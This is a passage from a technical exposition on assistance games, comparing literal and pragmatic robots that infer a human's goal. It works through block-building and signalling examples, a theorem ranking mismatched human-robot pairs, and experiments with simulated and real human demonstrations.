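Because a first-time user cannot know how the robot will respond to her, many designers assume that she takes no account of what it learns. They fix a literal human model before planning starts, usually a Boltzmann-rational one, and compute only the robot's policy. Unlike the human in Fisac and colleagues' equations, this human values her actions without regard to the robot's belief, which removes the circular dependence between her policy and the robot's belief update. A planner can compute her action values for each goal by solving an ordinary Markov decision process, and those values give the probability of each action under that goal. The planner can then derive the robot's belief update from these probabilities before considering any robot policy. This makes the human part of the environment and reduces the problem to a single-agent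 POMDP.

### The problem that remains

In the worst case, this POMDP is as hard as POMDPs in general, even though the goal never changes during a game. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) include the human's policy in the problem definition and let it be any rule, good or bad, that depends on the state and the goal. They prove that deciding whether a robot can reach a given expected reward within a limited number of steps is still PSPACE-complete.

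Their proof starts from a logical formula whose variables two sides take turns setting to true or false. The problem is to decide whether the second side can always make every clause true. In the game, the human sets the first side's variables by flipping coins, and the robot sets the second side's. The goal is one clause, drawn at random and hidden from the robot, and the reward is 1 if that clause turns out true. The robot can be certain of earning 1 only if it can satisfy every clause however the coins land. Every action in this game has a predictable effect. That restriction makes ordinary POMDPs easier (NP-complete), but here the human's coin flips reintroduce uncertainty.

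Fern and colleagues call such games pathological, because the human's actions reveal almost nothing about her goal until it is too late for the robot to help. They get better results when the robot can only offer help that the human is free to ignore, and earns a bonus of 1 whenever she accepts. A simple robot that looks one step ahead then loses, on average, at most the entropy of the goal distribution compared with a robot that knows the goal. With 1,024 equally likely goals, it misses at most ten bonuses on average, no matter how long the game lasts.

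Laidlaw and colleagues used the same shortcut at a much larger scale, for house building in Minecraft. They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that learns directly from rewards. Working with a simulated human, the best PPO robot built only about 7% of the house. They think PPO failed because it had to learn both what the human wanted and how to help from the same noisy signal. Their own method, AssistanceZero, trains one neural network to predict the goal, predict the human's next action and choose the robot's action, and uses the predictions in a tree search. Its robot built 27% of the house, and the simulated human needed 158 building actions instead of 200.

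The human model in that experiment was fixed but not Boltzmann-rational, because Laidlaw and colleagues had trained it to imitate recorded players. A designer can fix any human model in advance, including one that teaches, and doing so removes the circular dependence between the human's behavior and the robot's interpretation of it. The separate choice to make the model literal limits what the robot can learn from the human.

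### The block-building game

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show this limit in a game with two possible shapes. A human and a robot have already placed two blocks. The human places the third and then the robot places the fourth, each either at the side of the structure or on top. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. A correct placement earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1.

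If she wants shape A, the rewards are:

| | Robot: side | Robot: top |
|---|---|---|
| Human: side | 2 | 0 |
| Human: top | 0 | −2 |

If she wants shape B, they are:

| | Robot: side | Robot: top |
|---|---|---|
| Human: side | 0 | 2 |
| Human: top | 2 | 0 |

A literal human who wants A and makes no mistakes puts her block at the side. If she wants B, both places suit her equally well, so she picks each one half the time.

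Let b be the robot's starting belief that she wants A. If it sees her place a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

(1 × b) / (1 × b + 1/2 × (1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b).

If b is 0.2, the new belief is 0.4/1.2 = 1/3. If the literal robot assumes that she sometimes errs, her action is weaker evidence and the belief rises less, to 0.31 when β = 1. Assuming a more rational human brings the belief closer to 1/3 but never past it.

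The limit arises because her two options are equally good when she wants B. More generally, if a literal human has k equally good actions for one goal and m for another, seeing an action that is good for both multiplies the odds of the first goal by at most m/k. This factor is 2 in the block game, as it was in the original grass example. But the human in the grass example could walk again, while in the block game she has only one block left to place.

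*One Step to Alignment* (Lazarski, 2026) traces the limit to the assumption that the human acts in isolation while the robot passively observes. A human who knew the robot was trying to tell A from B would have a reason to avoid the side when she wanted B. The literal model leaves out that reason, so the robot cannot count her choosing the side as evidence that she doesn't want B.

### Why she cannot get shape A

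After a side placement, a robot with belief p in shape A expects 2p from placing its own block at the side and 2(1 − p) from placing it on top. It chooses the side only if p is above 1/2. Since p is at most 2b/(1 + b), b must be above 1/3. With b = 0.2, the robot expects 0.67 from the side and 1.33 from the top, so it chooses the top.

If she instead places her block on top, the robot becomes certain that she wants B, because a literal human who wanted A would never do that. It then puts its own block at the side. Whatever she does, the finished structure has one block at the side and one on top, which is shape B. If she wanted A, she earns 0 instead of 2. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot incorrigible, because she has no action that would correct it.

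The pair earns 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on average over both goals, while a robot that knew the goal would earn 2 every time. Letting the players take turns finding best responses does not help. For each goal, the human's two actions earn the same reward, 0 if she wants A and 2 if she wants B, so she has no reason to change. Even if she started choosing at random, the robot's best replies would not change.

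### One round of teaching

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac get the players out of this position by adding noise to the literal robot. They compute four policies in order, each from the one before:

1. The literal human chooses as described above.
2. The literal robot forms its belief as described above, but then chooses its action by a Boltzmann rule. Its rationality is βᴿ, while the human's is βᴴ.
3. The pedagogic human works out what each of her actions would earn with this noisy robot, and picks the best.
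4. The pragmatic robot infers the goal on the assumption that she did so, and then acts on its new belief.

With b = 0.2 and βᴿ = 1, the literal robot places its block at the side 34% of the time after she chooses the side, and 88% of the time after she chooses the top. Her actions are then worth:

| | She chooses the side | She chooses the top |
|---|---|---|
| She wants A | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| She wants B | 1.32 | 1.76 |

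The human's options are no longer tied. If she wants A, she does better placing at the side, because the robot will occasionally follow her there. If she wants B, she does better placing on top, because the robot is then more likely to complete the shape correctly than if she places at the side. A perfectly rational pedagogic human therefore always chooses the side for A and the top for B, so the pragmatic robot can tell the goals apart with certainty.

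The computation stops here. If the pragmatic robot sees her choose the side, it also chooses the side and completes A. If it sees her choose the top, it chooses the side and completes B. She and the robot earn 2 whichever shape she wants. No other pair of deterministic policies achieves this, so they don't have to choose between competing codes as they did in the button game.

The robot's action is the same in both cases. A robot that formed no beliefs and always placed its block at the side would do equally well, as long as the human knew where it would place the block. In this game she needs a reply she can rely on, and she does not get one from the literal robot, which places its block on top after seeing hers at the side. The robot's inference would matter more in a game where the two goals required different replies.

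### When one round is enough

In general, one round of this reasoning need not lead to the best pair of policies. Milli and Dragan note that the recursion could continue, and that in theory deeper levels are always better for the players. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify a class of games, which they call action-separable, where there is nothing left to gain after the first round. Write V(s; θ) for the most the pair could earn from state s if the robot already knew the goal θ. The game must meet two conditions:

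- For every goal, the actions that are best for the pedagogic human are not best for her under any other goal.
- After any of these actions, a robot that knew the goal could still bring the total reward up to V(s; θ).

The first condition means that she has a distinct signal for every goal. The second means that sending it costs her nothing.

To prove that the resulting policies are optimal, suppose that her goal is θ and that she takes one of her best actions for it. As βᴴ goes to infinity, the probability that she would take this action under any other goal goes to zero, while under θ it stays above zero. By Bayes' rule, the pragmatic robot's belief in θ goes to 1. It can then act as if it had been told the goal, and by the second condition the pair earns V(s; θ). No pair can earn more, because telling the robot the goal never lowers the best achievable result. This holds for every goal,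 so the policies are optimal for any starting belief that gives each goal some probability. Like any optimal pair, they are also best responses to each other.

The result covers the rest of the game, however many steps it has, because all the uncertainty is gone after her first action. The remaining steps are an ordinary Markov decision process with a known goal.

### The algorithm

The algorithm first checks that a game is in this class and then gives the solution. It assumes that someone has already solved the full-information problem, so that for each goal it can look up what every pair of actions is worth when both players know the goal. It then does the following:

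1. For each human action, compute the literal robot's belief after seeing it, and from that the noisy robot's probabilities of replying in each way.
2. For each goal, compute what each human action would earn with these replies, and list the best actions.
3. If an action is on the lists of two goals, stop and report failure.
4. If a listed action makes it impossible to reach V(s; θ), stop and report failure.
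5. Otherwise, return the lists. The human picks an action from the list for her goal, and the robot looks up which goal that action belongs to and acts accordingly.

The running time is O(|Θ| |Aᴴ| |Aᴿ|), because the slowest step goes through each combination of a goal, a human action and a robot action once. With 5 goals, 5 human actions and 10 robot actions, there are 250 combinations, compared with more than 300 million pairs of policies in the one-round game. In a long game, solving the full-information problem can take much longer, but it only requires solving one ordinary Markov decision process per goal. A designer who uses a literal human model has to do similar work anyway.

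Nothing in the algorithm searches over the robot's plans, so it avoids the exponential growth that slowed down Malik and colleagues' planner.

### Which games qualify

The grass game with rewards qualifies. If grass is allowed, the pedagogic human walks on it, which does not reduce the reward of 1 for the robot's shortcut. If grass is forbidden, she stays on the pavement, as she would have done anyway. The algorithm finds the natural code, which is optimal.

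Giving each goal its own signal requires at least as many human actions as goals. The hard games of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues never meet this requirement. In these games, the human has k signals, and there is one goal for each element to be covered. If k were at least the number of elements, the coverage problem would be trivial, because the robot could use a separate set for each element. The algorithm therefore reports failure on all of these games, so its speed doesn't conflict with the hardness proof.

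Realistic tasks often fail the requirement too. In the Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues, a player has more than 20,000 possible actions, most of them invalid at any moment, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Even if the human could use all 20,000 actions freely as signals, she would need more than 90 in a row to identify one house. A method that must identify the goal in one step cannot handle this. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave for future work the case where an action narrows down the goals without identifying one, and the extension to several steps.

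The requirement is also stricter than necessary for good assistance. In the tools game, the human has two buttons and six possible goals. The best pair of policies still always gets her the right tool, because the robot only has to know which of two boxes to bring, but the algorithm fails at step 3.

Having enough actions does not guarantee success either. The method also needs literal behaviour to differ at least a little between goals, as it does in the block game. The game with a red and a blue button has two free signals for two goals, but literal behaviour is the same for both goals, so both buttons end up on both lists. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compare the convention that the method produces to one of Schelling's focal points, with the literal human determining what stands out.

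Even a small loss from signalling makes the algorithm report failure. Suppose permitted grass is muddy, so the human loses 0.1 by walking on it. If the robot already knew that grass was allowed, she would keep to the pavement and the pair would earn 1. When she has to walk on the grass to signal this, the pair earns 0.9, so the second condition fails. The policies from one round of teaching are still the best available, averaging 0.45, because without a signal the robot would stay off the grass and the pair would earn nothing. So when the algorithm reports failure, its policies may still be optimal, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. Teaching in the office-supplies game involves the same kind of small loss.

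### How rational the human has to be

The theorem holds in the limit of a perfectly rational human. When the human is noisy, the pragmatic robot's belief depends on how strongly she prefers the right signal. The table shows the belief in shape A after a side placement, with b = 0.2 and βᴿ = 1.

| βᴴ | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
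| 10 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| No noise | 1/3 | 1 |

When the human is very noisy, the pragmatic robot learns no more than the literal one. It starts to help her build A once its belief passes 1/2, which first happens when βᴴ is a little below 3.

These figures also depend on βᴿ, the rationality of the literal robot she is reasoning about. A highly rational literal robot almost never follows her to the side when b is below 1/3, so she gains very little by choosing one place over the other. If she wants B, the difference between her two options shrinks roughly like 2 exp(−κβᴿ), where

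κ = 2(1 − 3b) / (1 + b).

βᴴ has to grow exponentially in βᴿ to keep the human's choices reliable. For b = 0.2, κ is 2/3, and the table shows how large βᴴ must be before a human who wants B chooses the top in 99% of cases.

| βᴿ | βᴴ needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 69 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 67 |
| 10 | 1,800 |
| 20 | 1.4 million |

A very noisy robot also causes problems because its replies hardly depend on what she does, but the required βᴴ then grows only in proportion to 1/βᴿ. The exponential growth disappears if b is 1/3 or more, since the literal robot then does not prefer the top after she chooses the side.

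This is less serious than it looks for a designer computing both policies, because the noisy literal robot is only a step in the calculation. The designer can set βᴿ to 1 without ever building such a robot. But a person's choices depend on how she expects the actual robot to behave. If she expects it to be precise and to take her actions literally, she will see almost no difference between the two placements and may well choose between them at random.

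Unlikely goals remain hard to teach even with a convenient βᴿ. If b is 0.01, the robot starts out 99% sure of shape B, and the literal robot's belief in A can reach only about 0.02. With βᴿ = 1, the pragmatic robot's belief is also about 0.02 when βᴴ is 10, and it passes 1/2 only when βᴴ is about 270. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's claim that a human can correct the pragmatic robot in one step from any starting belief holds only if she never makes mistakes. With any fixed amount of noise, some starting beliefs are too strong for one block to overturn.

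### The experiment

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac test the method on the block game. They compute both robots' beliefs after a side placement while varying the starting belief and each player's rationality. As the human becomes more rational, the literal robot's belief levels off at 2b/(1 + b), while the pragmatic robot's rises towards 1. For b = 0.01, they also map the result across values of βᴴ and βᴿ. The boundary between a low belief and near-certainty follows the two growth rates, exponential for large βᴿ and proportional to 1/βᴿ for small βᴿ.

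The experiment simulated the human with a formula that fits the pragmatic robot's assumptions exactly. It therefore confirms the mathematics but gives no evidence that a real person with one block left would put it on top to show that she wanted shape B.

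## Which wrong assumption about the human costs more

A designer who does not know whether the human will teach the robot has to risk one of two mistakes. A pragmatic robot, which expects teaching, will misread a literal human, who doesn't teach, while a literal robot will learn too little from a pedagogic human, who does. Milli and Dragan proved that, under three premises, a pragmatic robot with a literal human never does better than a literal robot with a pedagogic human.

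### The theorem and its proof

Write U(H, R) for the average payoff when the human follows policy H and the robot follows policy R. The theorem needs these premises:

1. The human and the robot share one payoff. It can be the expected reward, as in an assistance game, or the accuracy of the robot's guess about the goal.
2. Each robot plays a best response to the human it assumes. No robot does better than the literal robot with the literal human, and none does better than the pragmatic robot with the pedagogic human.
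3. The pedagogic human does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal human does.

The third premise requires less of the human than the second requires of the robots. She can make any mistakes, as long as her teaching doesn't leave the pair worse off than if she had acted literally. Milli and Dragan call this an "improving response" and use it so that the theorem covers people who are not fully rational.

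The four possible pairs then have a fixed order:

U(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic),

where the human comes first in each pair. The proof takes one step for each inequality. The first holds because the pragmatic robot is a best response to the pedagogic human, so replacing it with the literal robot cannot help. The second is premise 3. The third holds because the literal robot is a best response to the literal human, so replacing it with the pragmatic robot cannot help either. The two mismatched pairs are second and fourth in this order, which gives the result.

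The proof links the robot's choices to the human's, so it needs a shared payoff. If the two players had different payoffs, the first and third steps would compare the robot's payoffs and the second would compare the human's, so the comparisons could not be chained together.

Milli and Dragan note that the proof works for any level of reasoning and the next one up, so it need not start from the literal human. It does not cover players two or more levels apart, because premise 3 compares each human only with the human one level below her.

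### The four payoffs in the block game

The differences can be large in the block game of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, where the human places the third block of a structure and the robot places the fourth. Suppose the human wants shape A with probability 0.2 and shape B otherwise, and neither player makes mistakes.

Both humans place their block at the side if they want A. If they want B, the pedagogic human places it on top, and the literal human chooses between the two places with equal probability. The literal robot ends up building B whatever the human does, and the pragmatic robot always places its block at the side.

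| Human | Robot | Payoff if she wants A | Payoff if she wants B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal | Literal | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |

In the last row, a human who wants B gets it only if she happens to place her block on top. If she places it on the side, the robot takes that as a request for A and completes the wrong shape. She earns 2 half the time and 0 the other half.

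The middle two rows are equal because teaching the literal robot has no benefit here. Premise 3 allows this, since it requires only that teaching does no harm.

The theorem's ranking applies to averages over all goals, and the order can differ for a single goal. Someone who wants A earns 2 in the last row and 0 in the two rows above it. The pragmatic robot's mistake lowers the average more because four in five people want B.

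### When a premise fails

A human can break premise 3 by teaching a robot that doesn't respond to the teaching. This happens in the office-supplies game if the value θ of a paperclip lies between 0.4 and 0.6, because the literal robot then makes 50 of each item whatever it sees. A human who has learned to teach the pragmatic robot makes one of each item when θ is close to 1/2. With the literal robot, she gives up a little value at the start by doing this, and it doesn't change what she gets later. She averages 51.07, while a literal human would average 51.10.

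The second and third pairs have therefore swapped places. The mismatched pairs still follow the theorem's order, because the pragmatic robot with a literal human averages only 50.60, but nothing guarantees that order without premise 3.

*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) reports the opposite order for the mismatched pairs. In its simulation, one robot arm shows another how to arrange three blocks, and the score is the learner's success rate at recognising goals multiplied by its success rate at reaching them. With 100 demonstrations per goal, a naive teacher and a "pragmatic" learner scored 0.52, while a pedagogical teacher and a literal learner scored 0.31.

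This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the learners don't satisfy premise 2. The "pragmatic" learner has no model of the teacher. It gets an extra reward whenever it can recognise its own goal from its own movements, which makes it better at recognising goals in general. The literal learner was not a best response to the naive teacher, since replacing it with the pragmatic learner raised the pair's score from 0.15 to 0.52. With 1,000 demonstrations per goal, the gap between the learners was much smaller, and the mismatched pairs scored 0.76 and 0.73, in the order the theorem predicts.

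### Which robot to build

Milli and Dragan describe literal interpretation as "more robust" and suggest that a literal robot may be safer to use. But their theorem compares two human-robot pairs that differ in both the human and the robot. A designer chooses only the robot, so they need to know how the two robots do with the same human. The first step of the proof favours the pragmatic robot if the human is pedagogic, and the last step favours the literal robot if the human is literal.

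The ranking supports the literal robot for a designer who cares only about the worst case, because the literal robot's two payoffs always lie between the pragmatic robot's. In the block game, the literal robot earns 1.6 with either human, while the pragmatic robot earns 2 or 1.2, depending on the human.

A designer who cares about the average also needs to know how common each kind of human is. Let q be the probability that the human is pedagogic. Write G for what the pragmatic robot gains over the literal one with a pedagogic human, and L for what it loses with a literal human. The pragmatic robot is better on average when

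qG > (1 − q)L, or q > L / (G + L).

In the block game, G is 2 − 1.6 = 0.4 and L is 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4, so the pragmatic robot is better if more than half of the humans are pedagogic.

This threshold depends heavily on how likely each shape is. If b, the starting probability of shape A, is below 1/3, then G = 2b and L = 1 − 3b.

| Probability of A | Gain with a pedagogic human | Loss with a literal human | Pragmatic robot is better if q is above |
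|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.78 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.14 |

When few people want A, the pragmatic robot rarely has a chance to help one of them. Almost every literal human who places her block at the side wants B, and the robot builds the wrong shape for her. As A becomes more common, the gain grows and the loss shrinks.

Once b reaches 1/3, the choice of robot no longer matters. A side placement is then strong enough evidence of A for the literal robot too, so both robots always place their block at the side. With b = 0.5, a pedagogic human earns 2 and a literal human earns 1.5, whichever robot they work with.

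A robot can also allow for both kinds of human. If a fraction q of humans are pedagogic, a human who wants B places her block at the side with probability (1 − q)/2. After seeing a side placement, the robot's belief in A is

b / (b + (1 − b)(1 − q)/2).

With b = 0.2, this is above 1/2 exactly when q is above 1/2, so the robot acts like whichever of the other two would do better. More generally, a robot that plays a best response to the true mixture of humans earns at least as much on average as either of the others. But the designer has to estimate q. If the designer sets q to 0.9 when only a tenth of the humans are pedagogic, the robot acts like the pragmatic one and takes the same losses.

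### How severely the payoff punishes mistakes

The threshold on q also depends on how the pair is rewarded. In the original grass example, the robot watches one walk, and grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden. Suppose first that the pair gets a reward of 1 if the robot guesses correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Both robots guess that grass is forbidden after seeing the human on the pavement and that it is allowed after seeing her on the grass, so they do equally well.

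Now suppose the payoff is the natural logarithm of the probability the robot gives to the truth. This is 0 if the robot is certain and right, and falls without limit as the robot becomes more certain of something false. A robot does best by reporting its honest belief, so premise 2 still holds. With a literal human, the literal robot averages −0.48, while the pragmatic robot averages minus infinity because it sometimes gives the truth a probability of zero. Even a tiny chance of meeting a literal human would make the literal robot the better choice.

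A little noise in the pragmatic robot's model changes this. If pedagogic humans stay off permitted grass one time in twenty, and the robot expects them to, its average with a literal human is −0.79. The pragmatic robot is then the better choice when q is above about 0.70.

### Simulated humans and mismatched robots

Malik and colleagues measured how much wrong assumptions about the human hurt performance in their cooking game, with three ingredients and four recipes. They simulated four humans, who were either pedagogic or literal, and either rational or Boltzmann-rational ("noisy" in the table). They trained a robot for each human and paired every robot with every human. The table gives the proportion of games in which the pair made the right meal.

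| Actual human | Robot expects pedagogic, rational | Robot expects pedagogic, noisy | Robot expects literal, rational | Robot expects literal, noisy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic, rational | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Pedagogic, noisy | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Literal, rational | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Literal, noisy | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

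The human's behaviour affected success much more than the robot's assumption about it. Averaged over the four robots, the success rate ranged from 41% to 94% depending on the human. Averaged over the four humans, it was about 76% for three of the robots and 66% for the fourth, which expected a literal and noisy human. Malik and colleagues also point out that teaching protected the pair against the human's own errors. Noise lowered the average success rate by 3 percentage points when the human was pedagogic and by 29 points when she was literal.

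The table separates the effect of a pedagogic human from that of a pragmatic robot, which the ChefWorld results combined. With rational players, the literal pair succeeded 70% of the time. Replacing only the human with a pedagogic one raised this to 100%, so a pragmatic robot could not improve on it. In the block game with b = 0.2, however, a pedagogic human gained nothing until the robot became pragmatic too, so how much each player contributes depends on the game.

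With noisy players, the four pairs follow the theorem's ranking, at 0.97, 0.75, 0.48 and 0.41. The pragmatic robot does 0.22 better than the literal robot with a pedagogic human and 0.08 worse with a literal one, so it is better if more than about a quarter of the humans are pedagogic. But much of this advantage comes from the assumption about noise. The literal robot that expects a rational human does as well as the pragmatic robot with the noisy pedagogic human, and only slightly worse with the noisy literal one. A robot that expects many errors treats deliberate signals as possible accidents and learns less from them.

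Malik and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten versions of each kind of human. Some were Boltzmann-rational, some made a fixed share of their moves at random, and half had a bias towards waiting. Pairs with a pedagogic human again did much better.

### A result that appears to break the theorem

With the rational literal human, the robot trained for her succeeded 69.8% of the time, but the robot trained for a rational pedagogic human succeeded 74.3% of the time. The last step of the proof implies that the first figure should be at least as high as the second. That step assumes only that the robot trained for the literal human is a best response to her, so it holds however the pedagogic human behaves.

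Chance may explain the difference. Malik and colleagues report spreads of ±0.45 and ±0.46 for the two figures. These are close to the standard deviation of individual games that either succeed or fail, which is √(0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.46 at a success rate of 0.7. The precision of the averages depends on the number of games, which they do not report. With n games for each pair, the standard error of the difference is about 0.63/√n, so the observed difference of 0.045 is less than two standard errors if n is below about 800. A difference of this size would be unremarkable with 100 games and very hard to attribute to chance with 10,000.

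If the result is not due to chance, the literal robot cannot have been an exact best response by the table's measure, which is only whether the meal was right. The robot may have come from an approximate planner. It may also have maximised something slightly different, since a planner that discounts later rewards can choose a quick plan over a more reliable one.

### Comparing more than two human models

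A designer can run the same cross-play test on any set of human models. Laidlaw and colleagues did this in Minecraft with eight models. Two maximise reward, three imitate recorded players, and three combine imitation with planning. They trained a robot for each model and tested it for 100 episodes with each of the other models. The robots trained on the combined models did best overall, both in the share of the house the pair completed and in how few actions the human needed.

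These models differ mainly in how they predict a player's actions, rather than in whether she teaches, so the results don't show whether a literal or a pedagogic assumption is safer. The method can expose a robot that works only with the human it was built for, which is an advantage over the two-by-two comparison. But it tests robots only against the mistakes the designer thought to simulate.

### What a human who knows the code can achieve

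Replying to Milli and Dragan, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac say that a pragmatic robot gives the human more control over the outcome, "regardless of modeling accuracy". They say that in the class of games they study, the human can convey and achieve any goal, whatever the robot believed at the start.

The block game with b = 0.2 supports this, since the human's block determines the shape when the robot is pragmatic but makes no difference when it is literal.

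A weaker form of the claim holds in every shared-payoff game if the pedagogic human plays an exact best response to the literal robot. No human can then get a higher average payoff with the literal robot than she does, and by the first step of the proof, she does at least as well with the pragmatic robot. So a human who knows how each robot works can get at least as high an average payoff with the pragmatic robot as with the literal one.

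This is again an average over goals. Outside the class that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac study, a pragmatic robot can make a goal impossible to achieve. Suppose the human has two buttons and wants a red, blue or green object with probabilities 0.35, 0.25 and 0.40. A literal human presses the first button for red or green and the second for blue, so the literal robot brings green after the first button and blue after the second. Someone who wants red can't get it from this robot, so she loses nothing by pressing the second button instead. If she does, the pragmatic robot will bring red after the second button, because whoever presses it is now more likely to want red than blue. The average success rate rises from 0.65 to 0.75, but someone who wants blue can no longer get it.

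Even in the block game, the argument is about what the human could achieve if she knew the robot's code. A literal human who wants B can get it from the pragmatic robot by placing her block on top, but she doesn't know this, and half the time she places it at the side. The same robot earns 2 with a human who knows the code and 1.2 with one who doesn't. The phrase "regardless of modeling accuracy" therefore holds only for the outcomes available to her. The outcomes she will get depend on whether she behaves as the robot expects.

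The human may learn from experience, which gives the pragmatic robot an advantage that the ranking leaves out. If she wants B and places her block at the side, she sees the robot complete A and can try the top next time. With the literal robot, someone who wants A fails wherever she puts her block, so she has nothing useful to learn. Suppose she starts out literal and plays the game many times with new goals. The literal robot earns 1.6 per game throughout. The pragmatic robot earns 1.2 until she works out the code and 2 afterwards, so it earns more in total if she works it out in the first half of the games. This might help a robot that works with the same person every day, but not one in a museum exhibit that most visitors use once.

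Designers could also explain the code to users, although the instruction may not carry over to new tasks. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people to compare behaviours by one of two rules that a learning algorithm might assume. In a new task, the training had a detectable effect for only one of the rules.

Milli and Dragan also want to help people teach, but suggest that simpler robots may be easier to teach. In the cooking game, rational pedagogic humans succeeded every time with a literal robot that expected a rational human. But in the block game with b = 0.2, no human, however skilled, could teach the literal robot to build shape A.

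## What data from human users show

How well each robot does depends on how many people teach and whether they teach the way the pragmatic robot expects. Simulations cannot show either, because their programmers decide how the simulated human behaves. The most detailed comparison of the two robots on human data uses recordings of people moving across a grid of coloured tiles.

### Doing a task and showing it

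In *Showing versus Doing* (2026, first published in 2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues recruited 60 participants and excluded two for missing data. Each participant crossed a small grid to reach a yellow goal tile, which earned 10 points. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), so there were 2³ = 8 possible reward functions. Each point was worth two cents.

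All participants first played with all eight reward functions and learned by trial and error which colours were dangerous. The researchers then split them into two groups and told both groups which colours were safe. The "do" group played for points. Members of the "show" group also played for points, but were told that another person would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that they would earn that person's points as well.

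| | Do | Show |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of steps on coloured tiles, after the first one | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Average number of returns to an earlier tile | 0.10 | 1.38 |

The show group often went back and forth over safe colours. If purple were dangerous, they would lose 2 points for each extra step on a purple tile, so each step is further evidence that purple is safe. Both groups earned about the same number of points, since extra steps on safe tiles did not lower the score. The experiment shows that people teach when teaching does not lower their own score and they benefit from the learner's success. In the office-supplies game, the human gives up some reward to teach when she makes one staple and one paperclip. The experiment does not show how much reward people would give up in this way.

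Ho and colleagues also gave the recordings to a standard IRL algorithm, which assumes a literal human. The algorithm recovered the reward function more accurately from the show group's recordings. So the theorem's third premise, that teaching does not hurt a pair with a literal robot, seems to hold for these people.

In a separate experiment, participants walked to one of three goals. Those who had to show a partner which goal they were heading for took a path that ruled out the other goals more often than those who didn't (on average 1.82 times out of 3, against 1.05). They also swerved more on the way to the third goal, although the researchers' model predicted no difference between the groups there. Ho and colleagues suspect that people swerved to signal that they were heading straight for the corner where that goal was. A pragmatic robot that relied on the model would not have accounted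 for this signal.

### The same demonstrations, read by two robots

Milli and Dragan gave the tile recordings to a literal and a pragmatic robot. Each robot started by treating the eight reward functions as equally likely, updated its belief after every step, and guessed the most probable one at the end. The payoff was the share of correct guesses.

The pragmatic robot needs a model of a teacher. In this one, the human earns a bonus whenever the literal robot's belief in the true reward function θ rises:

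r′ = r + κ (bₜ₊₁(θ) − bₜ(θ)).

Here r is the reward from the grid, bₜ(θ) is the literal robot's belief in θ at step t, and κ sets how much she cares about teaching. She chooses her steps Boltzmann-rationally for r′. The parameter values came from a later study by Ho and colleagues, who picked them to match human demonstrations.

As expected, the pragmatic robot did better than the literal one when the demonstrations came from simulated teachers who followed this model. With the real show group, the literal robot did slightly better, although the difference was not significant. The literal robot also did better with the do group. These data therefore give a designer no reason to choose the pragmatic robot, even if all of its users are trying to teach.

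Of the two mismatched pairs, the literal robot with the show group did significantly better than the pragmatic robot with the do group, as the theorem predicts. The only result that went against the predicted order was that the literal robot did slightly better than the pragmatic robot with the show group. The theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that the pragmatic robot is a best response to the actual teachers, and this robot was a best response only to a model of them.

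### Teachers who did not always teach

Milli and Dragan's first explanation is that some people in the show group were not really teaching. They checked whether the literal or the pedagogic model fitted each participant better. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the do group, while the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the show group.

In a simulated show group where 70% of the humans were pedagogic and the rest literal, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

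In a second simulation, each person mixed the two strategies, choosing each step from the pedagogic model with probability α and from the literal model otherwise. A value of α = 0.5 best fitted the show group as a whole, and the pragmatic robot was still right 97% of the time with humans simulated at that value. When each simulated human instead had the α that best fitted one real participant, the robot's accuracy fell to 90% again. Differences between people therefore reduced the robot's accuracy more than having everyone mix the strategies equally.

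This explains only part of the result. Even at 90%, the pragmatic robot does better than the literal one in simulation, but not with real people. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the model in ways nobody has identified, and that the literal robot handles these departures better. They consider this a stronger argument for the literal robot than its robustness to different values of α.

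Giving the pragmatic robot the mixture as its human model did not help it with real people either, although the mixture fitted their behaviour far better than either pure model, even with α = 0.01 or 0.99. A likely reason is that a model's likelihood score drops sharply when people do something to which the model gave a tiny probability. If the pedagogic model gives a step a probability of one in a million and the literal model gives it 0.3, mixing in just 1% of the literal model raises the probability to about 0.003, some 3,000 times higher. A few such steps can greatly improve the fit without adding much information about the goal.

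### Better prediction, worse inference

Milli and Dragan prove with a small example that a model which predicts behaviour better can be worse for inferring goals. There are two goals, A and B, and three actions. The data consist of nine observations:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Goal B | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Two models of the human agree about goal A and disagree about goal B:

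| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal A, both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
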